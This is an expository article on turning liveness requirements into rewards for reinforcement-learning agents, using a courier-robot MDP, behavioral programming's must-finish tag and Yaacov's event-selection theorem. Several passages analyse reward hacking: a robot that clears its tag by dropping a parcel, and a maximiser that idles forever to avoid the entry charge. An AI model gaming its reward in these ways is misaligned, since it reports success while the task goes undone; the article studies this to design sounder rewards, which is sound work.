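# Reward shaping for liveness in Markov decision processes: when a learning agent is guaranteed to finish, and how it can game a must-finish tag

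## Liveness requirements, Markov decision processes and the must-finish tag

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually comes to favour the actions that have brought it more reward. A liveness requirement is a demand that something must eventually happen. For example, a courier robot must eventually hand over its parcel, and a server must eventually answer a request. Designers who want a learning agent to meet such a requirement have to turn it into rewards. This is awkward because each reward arrives at a particular moment and later rewards usually count for less, whereas "eventually" sets no deadline. An agent may also find ways to collect the reward without delivering the parcel.

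The model of an agent that acts under uncertainty comes from reinforcement learning. Liveness comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. The must-finish tag, which marks a state where some task is still unfinished, also grew out of program verification.

### A robot with a parcel

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) introduces MDPs with a robot on a small grid. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. A courier robot with the same chance of failing to move is an even smaller example.

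| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Depot (no parcel in hand) | accept | the robot takes a parcel into the hall |
| | idle | the robot stays at the depot |
| Hall (parcel in hand) | drive | it delivers with probability 0.6 and stays in the hall with probability 0.4 |
| | stairs | it delivers with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1 |
| | wait | it stays in the hall |
| Delivered | stay | nothing changes |
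| Stuck (fallen, parcel in hand) | stay | nothing changes |

A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, or a probability for each action. A policy may also depend on the whole history, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that one that depends only on the current state is enough for reaching a target. A run is one infinite sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. A job that ends still gives an infinite run, because the last state repeats. For example, if the robot accepts the parcel and then keeps driving, one possible run passes through the states depot, hall, hall and delivered, then stays in delivered forever.

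Since driving can fail, the same policy can produce many different runs. The chance that n attempts in a row all fail is 0.4^n, which is about one in ten thousand for ten attempts and shrinks towards zero as n grows. A run in which the robot drives forever and never arrives is possible but has probability 0. Under this policy, the robot therefore delivers almost surely, meaning with probability 1. A robot that takes the stairs delivers with probability 0.9.

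The robot receives a reward of 1 on the step that delivers the parcel and 0 on every other step. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. V is the expected return, from the hall, of a robot that always drives. With probability 0.6 it receives the reward at once, and with probability 0.4 it is back in the hall one step later, so V = 0.6 + 0.4γV. Solving for V gives 0.6/(1 − 0.4γ), which is 0.9375 when γ is 0.9. For the same γ, taking the stairs has an expected return of 0.9, and waiting one step and then driving has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.9375, or about 0.844.

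For γ = 0.9, these three figures are the optimal action values, Q*, of the three actions in the hall. An action's Q* is the best expected return that the robot can still obtain after taking it. The best policy picks the action with the highest value, here driving. A learner has to estimate these values. *Extending Behavioral Programming Towards Improved Software Engineering Practices* (Yaacov, 2021) describes the standard algorithm, Q-learning, which corrects its estimates a little after every step.

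### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of property one might want to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His example of a safety property was that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and his example of a liveness property was that it does stop. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explained that he was generalising two properties that Robert Floyd had proved of sequential programs. Termination needed generalising because few multiprocess algorithms are designed to terminate. For the courier robot, "never take the stairs" is a safety requirement and "eventually deliver the parcel" is a liveness requirement.

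Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the exact definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness*, eight years after the word was introduced. They treat a property P as the set of infinite sequences of states that have it. P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite opening stretch that cannot be continued into a sequence in P. For example, "the robot never takes the stairs" is a safety property, because once the robot has taken them, nothing it does later can make the property true. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some infinite continuation β such that α followed by β belongs to P.

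It follows that no finite observation can refute a pure liveness requirement. Even after the robot has waited in the hall for ten thousand steps, it could still make the delivery on the next step. Only the whole infinite run, which nobody can observe, could show that it never delivers.

In practice there are two ways around this. One is to set a deadline. "Deliver within fifty steps" is a safety property, because after fifty steps without a delivery, nothing that happens later can satisfy it. The other is to know the MDP. "Eventually deliver" remains a liveness property even for a robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs, because Alpern and Schneider's definition allows any continuation, including ones that the MDP makes impossible. But an observer who sees the robot there and knows that nothing leads out of that state can conclude that the parcel will never arrive. Without a model, the observer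 can't tell a very long wait from an endless one.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "Deliver the parcel, and do not take the stairs before that", avoiding the stairs is the safety part and delivering the parcel is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can always separate the part that a finite run can violate from the part that it cannot.

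### Finishing once and finishing again and again

Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, expresses such requirements compactly. Two of its operators are enough here. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from temporal-logic instructions, defines F φ as requiring φ to hold at least once in the future, and G φ as requiring φ to hold at all steps from the current one onward.

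Reachability, written F goal, is the objective of visiting a goal state at least once. What the agent does afterwards makes no difference. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) call it the most basic temporal specification and point out that richer ones can be reduced to it. To maximise the chance of meeting a complicated requirement, one finds the states from which some policy meets it almost surely, then maximises the probability of reaching them.

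The Büchi condition is the objective of visiting a marked set of states or transitions infinitely often. Its formula is G F done, which means that at every step of the run, another "done" still lies ahead. The order of the operators matters, because F G done would mean that from some point on "done" holds at every step. In *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024), a robot must eventually reach its target, which is a reachability objective, and must recharge infinitely often, which is a Büchi condition.

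The courier robot can illustrate both with one more action, *return*, which takes it from the customer's door back to the depot, where the next parcel is waiting. If "done" marks the delivered state, a robot that hands over one parcel and then stands at the door forever satisfies G F done, because it is in a marked state at every later step. "Done" should therefore mark the transition in which the robot hands over the parcel.

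A robot that always takes the stairs meets the reachability requirement with probability 0.9, but it meets the Büchi condition with probability 0 because it has to survive the stairs on every delivery. Its chance of making n deliveries in a row is 0.9^n, which is about 12 per cent for twenty parcels and tends to zero as n grows. A robot that always drives, returns and accepts the next parcel satisfies both requirements almost surely.

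In a finite MDP, we can recognise almost-sure success without computing any probabilities. A policy meets a Büchi condition almost surely if, from every state it can reach, it can still reach a marked one. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) starts from this characterisation. The stairs fail this test because they can lead to the stuck state, from which no more deliveries are possible, and they would still fail if the fall were a thousand times less likely.

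### Behavioral programming and the level crossing

The must-finish tag comes from behavioral programming, a style of software development. Harel, Marron and Weiss introduced this style in 2010, according to *BPjs* (2018), a paper about a version for a scripting language. A behavioral program consists of independent threads, each usually responsible for one requirement. Before every step, each thread declares which events it requests, which it waits for without requesting, and which it blocks. An arbiter then selects one event that some thread requests and no thread blocks. The threads that requested or waited for this event move on, and the others stay where they are.

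A water mixer shows why this is useful. In the version in *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025), one thread requests three small pours of hot water and another requests three of cold, and the pours can come in any order. If someone later decides that two hot pours in a row are dangerous, they can leave the existing threads unchanged and add one that waits for a hot pour, then blocks further hot water until something else has happened.

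Blocking makes safety requirements easy to enforce. If an event must not happen in some situation, a thread blocks it, and the program is correct by construction. Yaacov explains in a 2021 thesis that the original protocol has no equivalent for liveness. A thread can request an event, but a request only makes the event eligible, and the arbiter can keep choosing other events.

Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss show the gap with a level crossing, where a railway crosses a road. One of their eight requirements asks for at least three freight trains. F stands for the passage of a freight train, and M and P stand for other events at the crossing. The run FMFMFM followed by P forever is acceptable, but MMMF followed by P forever is not, because only one freight train passes. A thread that requests F three times cannot prevent the second run, because the arbiter can pick P every time and leave the remaining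 requests pending forever without any thread breaking a rule.

The obvious repair is to block all other traffic until three freight trains have passed. This guarantees the three trains, but it also imposes an order that the requirement does not specify, which rules out the acceptable run in which F and M alternate.

A thread can put the must-finish tag on its current state to show that it still has a task to complete. The freight thread keeps its tag on until the third freight train has passed. Other threads can still request and block events, and the tag does not fix the order of the trains. However, the arbiter must now choose events so that no tag stays on forever.

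Verification tools for behavioral programs already had something similar. Yaacov recounts that Harel and colleagues let threads mark states as "hot" and used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for violations, to look for cycles made up entirely of hot states. This detects a liveness failure in a finished program but does not steer the program away from one while it runs. Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss offer two ways to steer it. One translates the tags into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts a run if the run passes through certain states infinitely often. The other treats the arbiter as an agent in an MDP and attaches a reward to the tag. The journal version, *Adding liveness to behavioral programming* (2025), adds a user study with positive results, particularly on how closely the parts of a program matched the requirements behind them.

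### What counts as a live run

The tag can be defined in any MDP, with or without behavioral threads. For each task i, let L_i(s) be 1 if task i's tag is on in state s and 0 if it is off. A run s_0, s_1, s_2, ... is live if, for every task i and every time n, there is a time m ≥ n at which L_i(s_m) = 0, meaning that no task's must-finish tag stays on forever. As a formula, this is G F ¬tag_i for every task i, so each task contributes its own Büchi condition.

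The tags have to be separate. Suppose two couriers work overlapping shifts, so that one of them always has a parcel in hand. Some tag is always on, but each tag goes off again and again, so the run is live. A single tag for "something is unfinished" would never go off, and the run would count as a failure. The same choice arose in the older tools. According to Yaacov, Harel and colleagues checked whether the program as a whole kept leaving its hot states, and Bar-Sinai later distinguished cycles in which one thread stays hot from cycles in which the threads take turns.

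For the single courier, a sensible first attempt is to switch the tag on in the hall and in the stuck state, and leave it off at the depot and after delivery. Runs in which the robot waits in the hall forever or ends up stuck at the bottom of the stairs are then not live. Runs in which it delivers are live, but so are runs in which it idles at the depot forever and never accepts a parcel. This tag therefore requires only that the robot eventually deliver every parcel it accepts, which is weaker than F delivered. To require F delivered, the designer must switch the tag on at the depot too. For repeated deliveries, the tag must go off only at the moment of a handover and come back on immediately afterwards.

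The definition also sets no time limit. A run is still live if the tag stays on for a hundred steps, then a thousand, then ten thousand, and so on, with a single untagged step between stretches. Designers who care about delay also need to add a deadline.

### Four questions for the designer

Whether any policy can finish the task depends only on the MDP, not on the reward. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the set of states from which some policy succeeds almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The courier in the hall could still deliver almost surely if driving worked one time in a hundred instead of six times in ten, but once it has fallen down the stairs, no choice of reward can make it deliver.

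The best policy under the chosen reward may not finish the task, even where finishing is possible. With a reward of 1 for a delivery and γ = 0.9, the best policy in the hall is to drive, which delivers the parcel almost surely. With γ = 0.5, driving has an expected return of 0.75 against 0.9 for the stairs, so the best policy takes the stairs, and one parcel in ten never arrives. The switch happens at γ = 5/6, a threshold that depends on probabilities a learner usually does not know. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a more general result from 2022, by Alur and others, that no translation from reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies, or even near-optimal ones, when an agent has to learn in an unknown MDP.

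Even when a reward has exactly the right optimum, the learner still has to find an optimal policy from samples. Under a PAC guarantee, the strongest one might hope for, the learned policy is nearly optimal with high probability after a number of samples fixed in advance. No algorithm can give this guarantee for reachability without any information about the transition probabilities, because a transition too rare to have shown up yet may decide whether the agent arrives. Palasamudram and colleagues explain that the guarantee becomes possible once the learner is given p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability (0.1 for the courier). Without p_min, a learner can still converge on an optimal policy in the limit.

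A tag can be cleared before the task is finished. Suppose the software clears the courier robot's tag whenever its gripper is empty, and the robot can let go of the parcel in the hall. Dropping the parcel there then produces a live run, even though the customer doesn't have it. Calculations about the MDP can all be correct without revealing this error, because they take the tag as given. To find it, someone has to compare the tag with where the parcel is.

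## Checking that the task can be finished at all

Before training, a designer who has a model of the MDP can compute the states from which no policy can finish. The same computation finds the states from which some policy finishes almost surely and those from which every policy has some chance of failing.

The courier robot example needs two more states to show all three cases. Suppose the depot also has an old goods lift that stops at random at either the hall or an annexe. The only way from the annexe to the customer is by the stairs.

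| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | accept | hall |
| | enter lift | lift |
| | idle | depot |
| Lift | ride | hall (0.5), annexe (0.5) |
| Hall | drive | delivered (0.6), hall (0.4) |
| | stairs | delivered (0.9), stuck (0.1) |
| | wait | hall |
| Annexe | stairs | delivered (0.9), stuck (0.1) |
| | wait | annexe |
| Delivered | stay | delivered |
| Stuck | stay | stuck |

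### Sorting the states

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues set out the standard algorithms in a 2011 tutorial, *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. To find the states from which finishing is impossible, the algorithm starts with a set containing only the goal and repeatedly adds any state that has an action with some chance of leading into the set. It adds the hall and the annexe first, then the depot and the lift. Only the stuck state is left out, so it is a dead end, a state from which no policy can reach the goal.

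Checking almost-sure reachability takes two nested loops. The outer loop keeps a set of candidates, which at first contains every state. In each round, the inner loop builds a new set, starting from the goal alone. It adds a state if some action there leads only to candidates and can lead to a state already in the new set. When no more states qualify, the new set replaces the candidates and the next round begins. The algorithm stops when a round leaves the candidates unchanged.

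| Round | Candidates at the start | States added to "delivered", in order | State dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six | hall and annexe, then depot and lift | stuck |
| 2 | all but stuck | hall, then depot and lift | annexe |
| 3 | delivered, hall, depot, lift | hall, then depot | lift |
| 4 | delivered, hall, depot | hall, then depot | none |

The annexe drops out in round 2 because the stairs there may now lead to a state that is no longer a candidate, and waiting never gets the robot closer to delivering. The lift remains a candidate until round 3 because the annexe was still a candidate when round 2 began. The robot can therefore deliver with probability 1 from the depot and the hall. It can also deliver from the lift and the annexe, but it cannot rule out a fall from either.

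The last round also gives a policy, which is to take in each state the action that got the state added. Here the robot accepts at the depot and drives in the hall. A robot that follows this policy never leaves the final set. If there are k states and the smallest positive transition probability is p, its chance of reaching the goal within k steps is at least p^k from any state in the set. The probability that it misses the goal in n consecutive stretches of k steps is therefore at most (1 − p^k)^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

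A designer can run both algorithms knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. But omitting a possible transition can change the answer. If driving had a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the robot for good, the hall and the depot would both drop out of the almost-sure set, and a model without that transition would wrongly include them. For machinery that can always break down, the almost-sure set may contain little besides the goal, so the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is more useful.

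Forejt and colleagues also show how to find the states from which some policy can avoid the goal forever. The search again works backwards from the goal, but adds a state only if all its actions may lead to states already in the set. In the courier's MDP it adds nothing, because the robot can idle at the depot or wait in the hall or the annexe, and the lift leads only to those last two. So from every state except delivered, some policy never finishes.

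### End components and repeated deliveries

A robot that must deliver repeatedly has no final state to reach, so it needs a region in which it can keep delivering. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, such that none of these actions can lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. The hall with the single action *wait* is an end component. With *drive* added, it would no longer be one, because driving may take the robot out of the hall to the customer's door.

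*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses two properties of end components. One is that an agent inside an end component can stay there forever and, almost surely, take each of the component's actions infinitely often. It can do this by choosing among those actions at random, since every action then has some minimum chance of being taken in each long enough stretch of the run.

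The other property is that, under any policy, a run almost surely ends up in an end component. This is because the states and actions that the run repeats infinitely often almost surely form one. If the run keeps taking an action, each possible result of that action almost surely keeps occurring too, so no action in the repeated set leads out of it. The run also keeps returning to every state in the set, so each must be reachable from the others.

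These properties turn a Büchi condition into a reachability problem, because the best probability of meeting the condition equals the best probability of reaching an end component that contains a marked transition. If a policy reaches such a component with probability q and then chooses at random among the component's actions, it takes the marked transition infinitely often with probability at least q. A run that takes a marked transition infinitely often almost surely ends up in an end component that contains it, so a policy's chance of meeting the condition cannot exceed its chance of reaching such a component.

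For live runs with several must-finish tags, the component must contain, for each tag, a state where that tag is off. For F G done, every state in the component must be a "done" state. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) covers the general case, in which a run must visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often.

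It is enough to find the maximal end components, those not contained in a larger one. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, describe a method that deletes every action that may leave the current set of states, then splits what remains into strongly connected components, the largest groups of states that can all reach one another. It repeats both steps on each group until no group splits further.

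Suppose the robot can again *return* from the customer's door to the depot. All the states except stuck can now reach one another. The stairs may lead to the stuck state, so the method deletes them, which leaves the annexe with only *wait* and cuts it off from the rest. Riding the lift may lead to the annexe, so the method deletes that action next, and then *enter lift* at the depot. The depot, the hall and the delivered state are left as an end component that contains the handover, so from any of them the robot can keep delivering almost surely. From the annexe, its best chance of doing so is 0.9, because it has to get past the stairs only once and can drive on every later trip.

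When the must-finish tag is off at the depot, idling there is by itself an end component with no tag on. The depot would therefore pass a check for live runs even if no path led out of the hall.

Finding the maximal end components is the slowest part. According to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018), the best known time bound then was on the order of the smaller of n² and m^1.5 for a graph with n vertices and m edges. Once the components are known, almost-sure reachability takes time proportional to m. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced the expected time for the whole problem to nearly linear. For models too large to list state by state, *INTERLEAVE* (2025) gives a faster symbolic algorithm, which works on compact descriptions of sets of states.

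### The best probability of finishing

From the lift or the annexe, the designer will want to know how good the robot's chances are. Let x_s be the maximum probability of reaching the goal from state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to s′ after action a in s. These values satisfy

- x_s = 1 if s is a goal state
- x_s = 0 if s is a dead end
- x_s = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · x_s′ for every other state.

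If the task is a single delivery, the equation for the annexe is x = max(0.9, x), where 0.9 comes from the stairs and x from waiting. Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. Forejt and colleagues note that the true probabilities are the least solution. The probability is therefore 0.9 from the annexe and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 for the lift.

Waiting is again a problem when the designer uses these values to choose a policy. In the hall, driving and waiting both have value 1, because a robot that waits can still drive later, so a policy that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never delivers anything. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by computing the values from below and changing a state's action only when the new action is strictly better.

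Computing from below means setting every unknown value to 0 and applying the equations repeatedly. After n rounds, x_s is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within n steps. The values rise towards the true ones, but the remaining error is unknown. Programs commonly stop when a round changes the values very little. Haddad and Monmege tried this with PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, on a chain of 21 states whose middle state has a 0.5 probability of leading to the goal. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM stopped after ten rounds and gave the probability as 0.000977 without a warning, which would have led a designer to think the goal was almost impossible to reach.

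An upper bound would expose the error, but starting every unknown value at 1 and applying the same equations until the two bounds are close doesn't work here. Waiting in the annexe carries the old bound over unchanged, so the annexe's new upper bound is always max(0.9, 1) = 1. The lift's bound depends on the annexe's, so it never changes either.

| Round | Lower bound (annexe, lift) | Upper bound with waiting (annexe, lift) | Upper bound after collapsing (annexe, lift) |
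|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.93 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.9, 0.942 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.95 |

Any end component without a goal state can cause this. In an example from Brázdil and colleagues, an agent can move back and forth between two states, and the best probability of reaching the goal from either is 0.5. Each state's upper bound stays at 1 because the other's does. Removing dead ends beforehand would not help, since neither state is a dead end.

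Collapsing each maximal end component into a single state fixes the problem. The new state keeps only the actions that can lead out of the component. If it has none, its value is 1 when the component contained a goal and 0 otherwise. In the annexe, this deletes *wait*. Collapsing does not change the maximum probabilities, because an agent inside the component can almost surely reach the best exit. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), an extended version of the work by Brázdil and colleagues, contains a detailed proof.

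After collapsing, the only end components left are the goal and a single failure state, so every run almost surely ends in one of them. Haddad and Monmege prove that the equations then have exactly one solution and that both bounds converge to it. They call the method interval iteration; others call it bounded value iteration. On the 21-state chain, the method took 10,548 rounds to bound the probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

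Haddad and Monmege also calculate an upper limit on the number of rounds in advance, using the smallest transition probability and the number of layers of states around the two end points. The courier's MDP has three layers and a smallest probability of 0.1. For a gap of 0.001 between the bounds, their formula gives a limit of about 20,700 rounds, but the bounds get that close after eight. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) points out that when a computer rounds numbers, convergence to a single solution is no longer certain.

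Brázdil and colleagues avoid visiting every state of a very large MDP. They simulate runs that follow the highest upper bounds, update only the states those runs visit, and collapse end components when a run gets stuck in one. On a model of a wireless network with about five million states, their method took half a second, while PRISM took 83 seconds. Rare events can slow the method down. On another model, the version that drew next states according to their probabilities took 67 seconds when a key parameter was 0.0001 and 11 seconds when it was 0.9999. Choosing the next state with the widest gap between its bounds cut both times to under three seconds. Brázdil and colleagues also give a version for a learner that can only sample the MDP but knows a lower bound on p_min.

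### Filtering events instead of learning

In a behavioral program, the arbiter chooses every event and nothing is random. Strongly connected components can therefore replace end components in the check. The arbiter can also use the check to run the program, without rewards or training. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* does this with a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets and accepts a run that visits each of them infinitely often.

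Each state of the automaton records where every thread of the program is. The automaton's transitions are the events the arbiter may select. Each thread i has an accepting set F_i, which contains the states where that thread's must-finish tag is off. A run is therefore accepted exactly when it is live.

The next step is to find the strongly connected components. A component is winning if the program can cycle inside it and it contains a state from every F_i, or if some path leads from it to such a component. The winning components together form the winning region. While the program runs, the arbiter rejects any event that would take the program out of this region and chooses freely among the rest.

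The level-crossing program needs at least three freight trains to pass, but it requests only three maintenance trains, and one of these has to pass between any two freight trains. If two maintenance trains go first, only one is left to separate freight trains, so at most two freight trains can pass. The filter therefore rejects a second maintenance train until a freight train has gone through, and it still allows every live run.

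Staying in the winning region keeps finishing possible but does not guarantee it. An arbiter that always picked a passenger train would never leave the region, and no freight train would ever pass. The arbiter also has to choose fairly. If it picks at random, with equal probability for each permitted event, the run is almost surely live, because in a finite program these random choices will eventually lead to an accepting state. The courier has the same problem in the hall, where it can wait safely without ever making a delivery.

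The filter also assumes that events have no random outcomes. If outcomes are random, an action within a strongly connected component may sometimes lead out of it, as taking the stairs does. The designer then needs end components and the almost-sure algorithm, and can restrict the robot to actions that keep it in the almost-sure set.

The main difficulty is building the automaton, because each added thread can multiply the number of states. Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss measured this on a simplified level crossing that required 50 freight trains and 50 maintenance trains on each maintenance line. The automaton had about 3,000 states with one maintenance line, about 200,000 with two and nearly 14 million with three. In larger versions, a few tens of millions of states did not fit in 200 GB of memory, and the estimates for the largest ran into the billions. When the full program is too large to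 check, a designer can still check a smaller version with, say, five trains instead of 300. This can expose requirements that conflict at any size, but it cannot prove that the full program has no dead ends. For the full program, Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss instead train a neural network on their tag-based reward.

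## The must-finish reward and what its theorem guarantees

The tag-based reward of Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss lets a learner discover from experience which events make a task impossible to finish, so nobody has to build the automaton. The reward first appeared in Yaacov's thesis, together with a rule for choosing events and a proof that the rule keeps a program live. Under this rule, the arbiter uses the learned values only to exclude events, then picks at random among the rest instead of trying to maximize reward.

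### A charge for starting and a refund for finishing

Take a single task, and let L(s) be 1 if its tag is on in state s and 0 if it is off. Moving from s to s′ brings a reward of

- −1 if the tag is off in s and on in s′
- +1 if the tag is on in s and off in s′
- 0 if the tag does not change.

If the courier's must-finish tag is on in the hall and in the stuck state, the robot receives a reward of −1 when it accepts a parcel and +1 when it delivers it. If it falls down the stairs, it never receives the +1.

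The reward for a step from s to s′ is always L(s) − L(s′). When we add up the rewards of the first t steps without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving L(s_0) − L(s_t). If the tag is off at the start, the running total is therefore 0 whenever the tag is off and −1 whenever it is on. The total never rises above 0, however many times the agent starts and finishes the task.

With discounting, the −1 for starting a task and the +1 for finishing it no longer cancel, because the +1 always comes later. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent starts a task at step 0 and finishes it at step 3. Its return is −1 + 0.9³ = −0.271. If it repeats this every six steps forever, each repetition counts 0.9⁶ times as much as the one before, so the return is −0.271/(1 − 0.9⁶), or about −0.578. The table compares these returns with those from a simpler reward that gives 1 for finishing and 0 for starting.

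| Behaviour (γ = 0.9) | Return with the entry charge | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Never takes the task on | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it on at step 0, finishes at step 3 | −0.271 | 0.729 |
| Repeats that pass every six steps | −0.578 | 1.556 |
| Takes it on at step 0, never finishes | −1 | 0 |

Without the charge, cycling collects more than twice as much reward as finishing once. A courier that could take a parcel back from the customer would do so to deliver it again. The charge removes this incentive, but it also gives every pass a negative net reward.

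### What an unfinished task costs

The exact size of the loss follows from the formula for the reward. In the discounted return, L(s_0) appears once, with weight 1. For every later step t, L(s_t) appears twice. It has weight −γ^(t−1) in the reward for arriving in s_t and weight +γ^t in the reward for leaving it, which together make −(1 − γ)γ^(t−1). Therefore

return = L(s_0) − (1 − γ) · [L(s_1) + γL(s_2) + γ²L(s_3) + ...].

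The bracket is the discounted number of later steps spent in tagged states. Since the weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) add up to 1, the whole subtracted term, T, is the weighted share of the future during which the tag is on. T ranges from 0 if the tag is never on again to 1 if it is on at every later step. For the single pass in the table, the tag is on in s_1, s_2 and s_3, so T = 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271.

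The identity also implies that, as γ approaches 1, the penalty for a single pass shrinks towards zero, while the penalty for the six-step cycle tends to one half, because the tag is on half of the time. At γ = 0.99 the two returns are about −0.030 and −0.508. Potential-based shaping would instead multiply L(s′) by γ, which would remove the penalty for tagged time altogether.

An agent that starts with the tag off has a return of −T, which reaches its maximum of 0 only if the agent never takes the task on. At the depot, the courier's value for accepting a parcel is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9375, or about −0.156, against 0 for idling. A courier that maximises this reward therefore never accepts a parcel. Its run is live because the tag never comes on, but it delivers nothing. More training won't correct this form of reward hacking, because idling is the optimal policy. An agent that starts with the tag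 on can't avoid the task in this way. Its return is 1 − T, so it has a reason to finish soon and then avoid further tasks.

Discounting can even make a maximiser choose a run that is not live when a live one is available. Suppose another courier has two options. It can take a parcel at once and carry it for ten steps, after which its work is over for good. Or it can idle for five steps and then be handed a parcel that cannot be delivered. At γ = 0.9, the first option returns −1 + 0.9¹⁰, about −0.651, and the second returns −0.9⁵, about −0.590. The maximiser therefore idles and ends up with the tag on forever.

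### The event-selection rule

The arbiter therefore has to use the values differently. At each step, it considers every event that some thread requests and no thread blocks, and adds that event's Q* to the total undiscounted reward received so far. The event passes if the sum is greater than −1. The arbiter then chooses uniformly at random among the events that pass. If a program has several tasks, each has its own reward and its own Q*, and an event must pass for all of them. The rest of the argument here covers only one task, because having several raises further difficulties.

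When the tag is off, the running total is 0 and an event passes if its Q* is above −1. When the tag is on, the running total is −1 and Q* must be above 0. The identity reduces both cases to one condition, that the running total plus Q* is above −1. Let T* be the smallest share of tagged time that any policy can achieve after the event. Then Q* = L(s) − T* and the running total is −L(s), so their sum is −T*. In a deterministic program, an event passes exactly when T* is below 1, which means the tag can still be off at some later step.

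The size of the value doesn't matter as long as the sum exceeds −1. If the parcel takes a hundred steps to deliver, accepting it still passes, although its value is very close to −1. A maximiser tends not to start anything, and this rule avoids that problem. For the courier at the depot, accepting and idling both pass, and the arbiter chooses between them with equal probability.

Yaacov's proof assumes that every tag is off at the start, which Yaacov calls a reasonable assumption that loses nothing in practice. But the thesis introduces the idiom with a thread that must do an action A three times, and that thread's tag is on from the first state. The running total for such a task is 1 higher than it should be. The sum becomes 1 − T*, which is never negative, so every event passes, including those that make the task impossible. A designer can fix this by starting the total at −1 for any task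 whose tag is on at the start, or by adding an untagged state before the first one.

With that correction, the rule makes the same decision as the automaton filter at the level crossing. After a second maintenance train with no freight train before it, the freight thread's tag could never turn off, so the event's Q* is 0 and the sum is −1. If the arbiter has the right Q*, it rejects the event without needing the automaton.

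### Why every live run passes

By Yaacov's theorem, every event in a live run passes the test. The theorem also guarantees that if the arbiter chooses at random among passing events, the run it generates is almost surely live.

The proof first establishes the two values of the running total by induction on the number of steps. It then shows that the non-zero rewards alternate, starting with −1, because the agent has to enter the tagged states before it can leave them.

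The discounted return from any step of a live run depends on whether the tag is on. If it is on, it must go off later, so the next non-zero reward is +1. Each later charge is discounted more than the refund before it, so pairing each refund with the next charge gives only positive sums, and the return is positive. If the tag is off, the worst case is an immediate charge of 1, and the refund that must follow keeps the return above −1. The identity gives both bounds at once. A live run always has another untagged step ahead of it, so its T is below 1 and its return is above L(s) − 1.

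Q* is at least as high as this return, since the agent can choose to continue as the run does. Adding the running total therefore gives more than −1 in either case, and the event passes. This holds at every step, so the rule never excludes a live run.

### Why a permitted run is almost surely live

Suppose the arbiter produces an infinite run that is not live. From some step onward, the tag is always on and the running total stays at −1. Every event the arbiter chooses after that step must then have a Q* above 0.

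An event chosen in a tagged state can have a Q* above 0 only if some path leads from it to a state where the tag is off. Otherwise, every later reward would be 0, whatever the agent did, and so would Q*. The events along that path also have positive values, because each leads to the same refund. They therefore pass the test, and at every step the arbiter could have started along a path that clears the tag. Yaacov concludes that the probability of never taking any such path is zero.

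That conclusion needs a bound on the length of the paths. Suppose there are k tagged states and at most m events pass in any of them. The shortest path to an untagged state then takes at most k steps, because a shortest path never repeats a state. From any tagged state in the run, the arbiter follows such a path with probability at least 1/m^k. As with almost-sure reachability, the probability that it fails in one stretch of k steps after another forever is therefore zero. The final tagged stretch of a non-live run could begin at any step, but the probability is zero for each starting step. Since there are only countably many starting steps, the total probability of a non-live run is also zero.

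### When no event passes

The proof is about runs that go on forever. It does not show that the arbiter will always have an event to choose.

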